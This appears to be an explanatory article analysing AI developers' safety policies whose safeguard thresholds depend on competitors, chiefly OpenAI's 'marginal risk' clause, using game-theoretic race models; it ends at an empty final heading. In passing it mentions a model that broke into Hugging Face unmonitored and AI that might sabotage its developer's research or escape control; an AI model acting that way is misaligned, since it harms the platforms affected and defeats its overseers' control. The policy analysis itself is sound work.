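# AI safety thresholds that depend on competitors, and whether they hold under pressure

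## How a safety threshold can depend on competitors

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will apply if it finds them. The companies that write these policies are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of their promises concern only their own models, but some also depend on what competitors have built, released or protected. These promises are competitor-contingent rules, and under them the same model can require strict protection one year and lighter protection the next. Governments have begun to write such rules too, and arms control and bank regulation used similar ones before AI companies did.

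Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use explicit capability thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the policies differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they call for tests, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete a model. The policies began as voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define risk tiers by model capability. Both let the developer decide where to set the thresholds.

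### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" biological threshold at a model that gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold at models that significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

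Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from the model. In the novice case, these mostly make it harder for the user to get the answer. The developer trains the model to refuse, runs filters that catch attempts to get round the refusals, monitors how people use the model, and exempts only trusted users from the filters. It also protects the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model without filters. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer's only remaining option is to delay.

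The developer decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, uses that report and other evidence to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and then whether the safeguards suffice. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final call. Neither company needs an outsider's agreement. Developers can err towards caution. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

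A threshold based on how much a model helps a user needs a baseline for comparison, and the choice of baseline determines whether competitors' models matter. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind, in the version of its policy that METR compared, used a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a model that can coach a novice through the work crosses the threshold even if ten other companies already sell one that does it equally well. Competitors can then affect only later decisions about which safeguards the developer requires or how much risk it accepts.

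### How competition enters the rule

A relaxing clause lowers a safety requirement when a stated fact about competitors, called the trigger, comes true. Suppose a rival releases a model that coaches novices as well as OpenAI's does, but has no filters. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, its framework permits but does not require it to reduce its own safeguards against biological misuse. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival. Staying more protective than the rival is not a strict floor, meaning a level of protection that the rule can't go below whatever competitors do, because the minimum drops if the rival's protection does.

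Another clause can tighten the requirements when a competitor improves its safeguards. If a rival develops a filter that blocks far more weapons questions at a similar cost, Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delaying a release until it has. The company's stronger commitments do include delay, but they apply only to models that could automate AI research, and one of them lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

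Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. A developer that judges its model this way is already comparing it with rivals' models, so it needs no separate clause about them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk at the last step, when the company decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Among other things, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if similar models have few mitigations, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

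In the novice example, only one company at first has a model that can do the coaching, and the model needs strong filters to pass. Then three rivals release comparable models with weak filters. The first company's next model can now pass the same test with less protection, so the standard has dropped without anyone having to decide on the change or announce it. Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself. Under its framework, as METR quotes it, the test is how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and on a plain reading a model stops being unique once another can do the job. OpenAI has both mechanisms. Besides its relaxing clause, it lists the baseline risk from other companies' deployments among the factors its Safety Advisory Group weighs when assessing safeguards, and it attaches none of the clause's conditions to that factor.

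Marginal risk is also hard to measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses assessing marginal risk but finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models. Without that comparison, a developer's claim that its model adds little risk rests on the developer's own judgment.

The same framework sets a threshold for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audit and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. The threshold therefore depends on a model's rank rather than the harm it could do, and it rises whenever the best closed models improve. An open model that could coach a novice would face the heaviest scrutiny if it arrived ahead of the closed models, and less if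 it arrived six months behind them. That is awkward because an open model can pose more risk than an equally capable closed one. A closed model may have filters, while anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and the framework itself warns that retraining can weaken a model's protections.

### Rewriting the rule

Each of these devices is a time-varying rule, designed so that the required level changes with stated conditions. A company that rewrites its policy instead replaces the rule, and it can do so for any reason, including one that involves its rivals.

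Companies often rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's latest text, counts four versions since May 2024. OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" grades, and its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the provision on rivals as one of the improvements.

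A developer can introduce a rule that depends on competitors when it rewrites its safety policy, as Anthropic did. Its earlier policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to do alone. Other rewrites have nothing to do with competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its framework, citing a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's own forthcoming model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack.

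Relaxing a rule under an existing clause and rewriting the rule may both result in weaker filters against a novice with bad intentions, but the clause gives outsiders more ways to hold the developer to its word. They can ask whether a rival really released the kind of model the clause describes and whether the developer announced the adjustment. If the developer rewrites the rule instead, they can ask only whether it followed its own amendment procedure.

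### The case for and the case against

The case for competitor-contingent rules is that the public faces the risk from all models together. If a novice whom one company refuses can turn to another company's unfiltered model, the first company's filters prevent little harm. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind makes the narrower claim that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The argument applies to misuse by a novice, who needs only one unguarded model, but much less well to a model that might sabotage its own developer's research, since a rival's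 carelessness doesn't make that sabotage less harmful. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind includes a comparison with other public models in its test for deploying models that people could misuse, but not in the corresponding test for models that could automate AI research.

One objection to this approach is that each developer can cite another to justify its own release. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of an attack by a novice is 1 percent while every capable model has strong filters, and 5 percent once at least one does not. Two companies release unfiltered models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the chance at 5 percent, so its marginal risk is zero. Together they have added four percentage points, but by this accounting neither is responsible for any of the increase. The company that released first did raise the risk at the time,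 but its marginal risk also falls to zero once the second company releases. The developers are aware of this problem. OpenAI gives avoiding "a race to the bottom on safety" as its reason for keeping its safeguards above the rival's level, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk others already impose. Whether these commitments are enough depends on what each company expects the others to do.

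### What it means for a rule to hold

A rule holds under pressure if a developer or government still follows it when doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Four questions test whether a rule meets this standard.

1. Did the rule state its trigger in advance? If a company names the trigger only afterwards, almost any event will do. A trigger can also be explicit and still loose. OpenAI's depends on whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" to its own, and two honest people could disagree about that for any pair of models.

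2. Who judged whether the trigger had occurred? In company policies it is usually the company that stands to gain from the answer, working from poor information. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. It does add a check in one situation: if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

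3. Did the rule change conduct at a cost? A developer that keeps filters it would have kept anyway has not shown that the rule did anything. Nor does every expensive act of restraint count. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of its training, and new monitoring that used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of the activity it monitored. Those were real costs, but OpenAI traced them to its own models and not to any rule about rivals. The question also presupposes a definite standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, objects that the 2025 text sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". Coggins (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reached the conclusion in the title by examining what the policy permits as against what it claims. If they are right,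 it would be hard to catch OpenAI relaxing its safeguards, because the text does not fix the level from which it would be relaxing them.

4. Could the bound party rewrite the rule? At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. For its regulatory framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Publication gives critics something to work with and may make a company hesitate. It does not let anyone outside refuse the change. A relaxing clause that a company has never used is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since the company may simply have found it easier to amend the policy.

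## What conditional rules do to rivals' incentives

When a developer publishes a relaxing clause, its rivals learn how it may respond if they cut corners. That could make them more or less careful, depending on how much they gain by moving first, how long they expect the contest to last, and how well each side can see what the other is doing. We can calculate these effects in a small game with invented payoffs.

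### Careful or fast

Two developers each choose whether to be careful and finish the tests and safeguards before release, or to be fast and skip some of them. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the rival's mirror them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 4 | 1 |

If two developers choose once between going fast and being careful, both will go fast. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better either way, so each earns 1 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the case for racing to artificial general intelligence but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racers may overestimate what they would win and that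 racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Different payoffs can change the best choice. If the lone fast developer earned 2 instead of 4, a developer with a careful rival would do better to be careful too.

Repetition can also rescue care. Suppose the two play round after round, and each follows the rule "stay careful until the rival goes fast, then go fast for good", which game theorists call a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A developer that stays careful earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that breaks ranks earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when

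δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

Competitive pressure, in its simplest form, is a larger prize for moving alone. If that prize rises from 4 to 10, the minimum discount factor needed to keep the rule rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78. A developer with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep the rule when the prize is 4 and break it when the prize is 10, although the rule and the developer's patience are the same. At a prize of 10, the developers could also do better by taking turns at being fast, for an average of 5 each, than by both staying careful.

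The discount factor, δ, depends on how likely the race is to continue as well as on how patient the developers are. If each round has a 50 percent chance of ending the race with an outright win, δ cannot exceed 0.5, however patient they are. A belief that the race will end soon therefore weakens a conditional rule in the same way as a bigger prize. If both developers know which round is the last, neither will be careful in any round. Nobody can punish a fast choice in the last round, so neither has a reason to be careful in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

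A relaxing clause resembles this rule, but it deters a rival only if the rival expects the response and loses by it. In the game, the rival's payoff falls from 4 to 1. A company that gives away an unfiltered model for reasons unrelated to the careful developer may lose nothing when that developer relaxes too. OpenAI's clause also permits a response without requiring one, so a rival can't count on it. If deterrence fails, the clause still benefits the developer, which gets 1 instead of 0, but not the public, which faces the risk from both companies.

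### When developers misread each other

The calculation so far assumes that each developer sees what the other did. Suppose instead that each mistakes a careful rival for a fast one in 10 percent of rounds, independently of the other. The chance that both read a round correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that mutual care lasts four rounds is then 0.81⁴, or about 43 percent, and the chance that it lasts ten is about 12 percent, even though neither developer ever means to break the rule.

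False alarms also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the mutual care it is meant to preserve may end anyway. If one false alarm puts both developers on fast from the next round, each future round of mutual care counts for only 0.81 of what it did before. The required discount factor rises from 1/3 to about 0.41. With the prize at 10, it rises from 0.78 to 0.96, which few developers in a close race would meet.

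Demanding stronger proof before relaxing reduces false alarms, but more real violations go undetected. If a developer notices a fast rival only half the time, the requirement rises from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 7/9 to 7/8 with the higher prize. OpenAI's condition that it must rigorously confirm a rival's release favours fewer false alarms.

A developer could also retaliate by going fast for a limited number of rounds, then forgive the rival and return to being careful. At a prize of 4, one round of retaliation is enough if δ is at least 1/2, since the rival gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 in the next round. At a prize of 10, the rival gains 7, and outweighing that takes five rounds of retaliation even if δ is 0.9. Stronger pressure therefore requires longer retaliation, which makes a mistake more damaging.

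### How small additions become a large risk

A developer can use marginal risk to justify a release without accusing a rival of anything. Suppose ten developers each make one release that adds an independent 1 percent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If each developer makes three such releases, the chance rises to about 26 percent. Every release would pass a test that allows up to 1 percent of added risk, so the test would never stop the total risk from growing.

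These developers add separate risks, unlike the two companies with unfiltered models, whose risks overlapped. Each developer accurately reports a 1 percent risk, but none is responsible for the total. Real risks probably fall between these two cases. To estimate the total, a developer has to know how much its model's dangers duplicate those of other models, which it can't learn by testing only its own.

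*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point to governments, arguing that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It likens several powers doing so to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27 percent.

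If the risk of disaster is the same whether one developer is fast or both are, it can restrain a developer only when its rival is careful. Suppose both developers suffer an expected loss of X from a possible disaster whenever either is fast. Against a careful rival, going fast now earns 4 − X and staying careful earns 3, so a developer stays careful if X is above 1. Against a fast rival, going fast earns 1 − X and staying careful earns −X. The developer loses X either way, so it goes fast however large X is.

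*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on a cancellation of this kind. In its model, the shared catastrophe drops out of the conditions for when players move, and the fear of coming second decides the outcome. In the small game, the cancellation holds only because the second fast developer adds no risk. If each fast developer instead adds its own loss of Y, a developer facing a fast rival gets 1 − 2Y by going fast and −Y by being careful, so being careful is better once Y exceeds 1. "Our model adds no marginal risk" is therefore a strong claim, because it implies that even a developer that fears catastrophe has no selfish reason to hold back after a rival has moved. A developer that wrongly believes the claim may have such a reason and overlook it.

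### Commitment, flexibility and who judges the trigger

A developer that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met wants to bind its future conduct but also keep room to respond to events. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in monetary policy and saving.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who always does what is best at the moment can end up with a worse result than one who follows a rule. In one example, society would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But everyone knows that once houses are built, protecting them will be the best choice. People therefore build, and the government builds the levees. This can happen even if the government plans ahead and makes no error at any step, because people decide whether to build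 based on what they expect it to do later.

Their argument allows a policy to depend on events that people can observe, but someone other than the policymaker must be able to tell what happened. In the game with the prize at 10, a developer might promise to stay careful unless its rival goes fast, while being the only judge of whether the rival has done so. Whatever the rival did, the developer gets the highest payoff in that round by claiming that the rival went fast. A rival that foresees this expects to get 0 if it stays careful, so it has a reason to go fast first. The promise then gives no more protection than having no promise, and wording the trigger precisely doesn't help unless an outsider can check whether the rival went fast.

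One response is to allow an exit but penalize its use. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) studied a government that appoints a central banker more hostile to inflation than it is. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds badly to shocks to output. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing the banker, with a penalty to itself if it does. In ordinary times, dismissal would hurt the government more than it helped. After an extreme shock, the threat of dismissal becomes believable, and the banker adopts a policy the government will accept.

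For this to work, escaping must be worth most when it is justified, which is not the case in the developers' game. Suppose a developer pays a fee whenever it declares that its rival is fast and relaxes. If the declaration is true, relaxing in that round raises its payoff from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. If it is false, relaxing raises the payoff from 3 to 4, also a gain of 1, or to 10 when the prize is 10, a gain of 7. Any fee large enough to stop the false declaration also stops the honest one. Over many rounds, the fear of retaliation makes lying less attractive, so some one-off fees can deter false declarations without deterring honest ones. With the prize at 10, this is possible only when the discount factor is above 2/3. An impatient developer under heavy pressure needs a penalty specifically for false declarations, which again requires someone who can tell false declarations from true ones.

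If the penalty for relaxing safeguards is embarrassment, its size is also uncertain. In a later article, Lohmann attributes the penalty for breaking an institutional commitment to audiences' reactions, and observes that some breaches damage credibility while others pass because nobody cares enough to object. A developer that must publicly acknowledge relaxing its safeguards therefore faces whatever penalty customers, staff and governments choose to impose. That penalty could be very small if they have stopped watching, or if they agree that the rival left the developer no choice.

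Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the case where nobody else can check the reason for an exception. They model a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Before choosing how much to save, she will also learn how much she needs the money, and only she will know. If an outsider could verify her need, she could avoid the problem with a contract that depended on it. Since nobody can, she has to decide in advance which options to take away from her future self. The best choice always includes a minimum level of saving that she must meet however much she claims to need the money.

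Suppose need runs from 0 to 10, and temptation makes her give future consumption only 0.8 of its proper weight. With a true need of 8, she will want to spend as much as a person without temptation would at 10. With a true need of 9, she will want to spend more than any possible need could justify. There is no point in letting her spend that much, and the best minimum starts to bind somewhat before her need reaches 8. In the model, stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. The paper also shows that if the probabilities of different levels of need meet a certain condition, no more elaborate rule improves on a simple minimum.

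Amador and colleagues extend the result to externalities, where each person underweights a good that benefits others. Safeguards are such a good, so the analogy with developers is fairly close. If only the developer can assess how serious its competitive position is, it should be free to lower its safeguards to a fixed floor but no further, even if it reports an emergency. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival does not set such a floor. Competitive pressure also makes the rule harder to design, because it can increase both the genuine need to relax safeguards, which calls for more flexibility, and the temptation to exaggerate that need, which calls for a higher floor.

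The theory considers a single decision-maker and leaves out rivals, fines and payments, all of which matter here. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of the theory's results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a pure waste of resources. A safety rule might therefore work better if exceptions to it are costly rather than free, even when nobody receives the money.

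### What formal models of AI races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of the conflict between speed and safety in AI, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can win by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety levels do.

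Safety levels in the model also depend on what the teams know about capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by e times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to four sets of values.

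| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout their model. They describe it as surprising that danger generally increases as teams learn more about one another's progress. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as in the last row, it is safer for all teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability. More teams usually mean more risk, but if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams can reduce the risk because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

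This result depends heavily on the model's set-up, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against rules that require developers to monitor their rivals. Each team chooses a safety level once, one team wins everything, and none can respond to the others' choices. A team can use information to decide how much care to drop, but not to hold a rival to a promise. The information is also about capability, whereas a relaxing clause usually depends on the rival's safeguards as well. The model doesn't show that knowing more about those safeguards would increase the danger.

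Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by letting firms respond. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' maximum speed. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the firms will race or pace, which means advancing at the same rate as the threshold.

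Whether firms race or pace depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective hazard. Suppose firms respond only to current positions, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Firms tied at the threshold then can't keep pacing permanently in equilibrium if the hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 both racing and pacing are equilibria, and above 1 only pacing is. Low risk therefore encourages racing, but firms count only their own lost profits, and society could find the same risk intolerable. Faster progress on safety makes pacing possible at lower hazards. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' maximum speed, the two cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

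In the middle range, a promise to slow down may need a conditional response from the other side. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss makes slowing down alone irrational, even though both firms would prefer that both slow down. A grim trigger, under which both firms slow down but race forever if either one races, can sustain the slower pace whenever each firm does at least as well when both slow down as when both race. This result assumes a limit on the hazard, because above some level a firm would harm itself by carrying out the threat to race.

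Hidden progress undermines this arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new capability. If safety advances at half of maximum development speed, a firm that races unseen for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead after its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, so they favour letting outsiders see internal progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same openness raises the risk of disaster. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can retaliate, while teams in the earlier, single-round model cannot. Developers in 2026 are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they watch one another's releases and react within months. But if they believe the next step will settle the race, they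 are in something like the single-round model.

Other recent models vary the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, a country has little reason to accept extra danger to come first, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting, the danger each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. In the small game, the change from 4 to 10 affected only the contest, and it more than doubled the patience players needed to remain careful. Models like these cannot establish how large the real prize is, and much of the disagreement about racing is over its size.

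People in experiments respond to rivals in roughly the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move and to who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which the unsafe choice always has a higher payoff in the current round, but each use raises the chance of losing everything at the end. From the fifth round on, the race stops with probability 0.2 after each round, which acts as a discount factor of 0.8, just above the 7/9 that care needed in the small game at the higher prize. The experiment on falling behind suggests that players become less cautious when a rival gains on them, even if no written clause allows it. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because staff, boards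 and regulators can all intervene, and companies rarely face a simple choice between safe and unsafe.

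## Clauses that let a developer relax when a rival lacks safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. The clause is in a short section headed "Marginal risk", and the company's announcement summarized it in two sentences. The two versions differ in several places, and the framework is the one that states the company's commitments.

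### The trigger and the conditions

In the announcement, OpenAI describes the trigger as a rival that "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it. The system must have High or Critical capability in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Critical is the upper threshold, for models that open up a new kind of danger. Any adjustment must stay within the area concerned, so a rival's unfiltered biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattack.

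Whether a rival's safeguards count as comparable depends on the ones OpenAI has "committed to", but those commitments aren't a clear yardstick because OpenAI offers its lists of safeguards only as illustrations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and argues that nobody could judge a level of security from its principles. If a rival trains its model to refuse dangerous requests but barely monitors its users, the framework doesn't settle whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

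Before relaxing its own requirements, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has built a dangerous model that lacks safeguards. OpenAI's announcement sets a slightly different test, that the risk landscape "has actually changed", and one more unprotected model might not change it. Either way, OpenAI has to assess the rival's model, which is much easier for some models than others. When OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous abilities, it uses versions that almost never refuse. It could retrain a rival's open-weight model to make such a version. It could not do this with a closed model, whose refusals may hide what it can do, and it could not test an unreleased model at all. Outsiders also see little of how a rival monitors its users or protects its weights.

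Even a developer with full access to a model can misjudge its capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI must tell the public if it adjusts its safeguards, but it does not have to name the rival or describe which safeguards it is weakening. OpenAI's announcement of the framework implies that this acknowledgement comes before the change, but the framework itself sets no date for it.

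OpenAI must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework doesn't quantify "meaningfully". The rival's model will already have raised the overall risk by then, so OpenAI has to count only the risk its own adjustment would add.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate that claim. The announcement leaves out the duty to share. The framework doesn't say who should receive the information, and it allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards.

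### How far the most careful developer could fall

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and their safeguards score 10 (A), 8 (B) and 2 (C) on a scale from 0 to 10. A's policy includes OpenAI's clause. A considers B's safeguards comparable to its own and C's not comparable, so C's release triggers the clause.

A could drop to 3, far below B, and still be more protective than C, because it only needs to stay above 2. If the clause required A to stay ahead of every rival, A could not go below 8. How far A can relax therefore depends heavily on which rival it is compared with, and A chooses that rival.

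Assessing overall risk could stop A much earlier, depending on how attackers choose a model. Suppose a model at level 10 never helps an attacker, a model at level 8 helps 20 percent of the time, and a model at level 2 helps 80 percent of the time. For the last column of the table, suppose also that A treats a relative increase of more than 5 percent as meaningful.

| How attackers choose a model | Chance of getting help, A at 10 | Chance of getting help, A at 3 | Lowest level A could justify |
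|---|---|---|---|
| All look for the weakest | 80% | 80% | Just above 2 |
| Half look for the weakest, half pick at random | 57% | 68% | 8.3 |
| All pick at random | 33% | 57% | 9.5 |

A can give up nearly all of its safeguards if every attacker finds the weakest model, because those safeguards then protect nobody, but almost none if attackers use whichever model they happen to have. Real attackers are probably a mixture, since a patient group would look for the weakest model while an impulsive novice might use the chatbot already on his phone. Nobody knows the proportions, so a developer that wanted to relax could pick an assumption near the top row and defend it in good faith.

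The outcome also depends on what C does next. Suppose A has dropped to 3 and C then withdraws its model. An attacker looking for the weakest model now goes to A and gets help 70 percent of the time. If A had stayed at 10, the weakest model would have been B's, which helps 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's clause has no expiry date and doesn't explicitly require the company to restore its old safeguards once the trigger is gone. If C had published its model's weights, withdrawing the model would achieve little because copies would still circulate, so A's reason for relaxing would last longer.

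A single score also hides the fact that two developers can each be stronger on a different kind of protection. The framework lists three kinds of protection against misuse: making the model hard to trick, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users. One developer might have better filters while another checks its customers' identities more carefully. Each could sincerely call itself the more protective of the two, and if both had OpenAI's clause, each could cite the other as its reason to relax.

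### Who would make the decision

The clause doesn't assign anyone to confirm the trigger. Under the framework's general rules, that would fall to the Safety Advisory Group and then to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

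It is also unclear who would do the technical work of confirming a rival's capabilities. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework's text doesn't depend on a team of that name, but rigorous confirmation would require specialists with time to do it.

### The criticism and OpenAI's defence

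Some safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the 2025 update at all, while others attacked the clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune the day after the release in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He argued that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

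Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is stricter, since it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet its own conditions. However, it is unclear how the clause applies to Critical models. OpenAI must halt their development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the clause covers Critical capability too. Depending on how one reads "the level of safeguards that we require", OpenAI could use the clause to lift a halt, or only to weaken safeguards it had already specified.

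OpenAI argues in the framework that a careless rival could raise the risk to the world and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards", so keeping every safeguard might be a heavy burden and protect few people. It presents the duty to stay more protective than the rival as a guard against a race to the bottom, and in its changelog it describes the provision as a way of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry".

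Marcus's charge is too strong, because a company that cared only about competition would have little reason to promise a public acknowledgement before weakening its safeguards. But OpenAI's defence is also overstated. Publicity could embarrass a careless rival only if OpenAI named it, which the clause doesn't require. In the three-developer example, the requirement to stay more protective still allowed A to fall from 10 to 3.

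Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, pointed out that some developers had launched models well before publishing the safety documents they had promised, or without publishing them at all. She concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far". The clause has the same weakness, because outsiders would learn of an adjustment only if OpenAI kept its promise to announce it.

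### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

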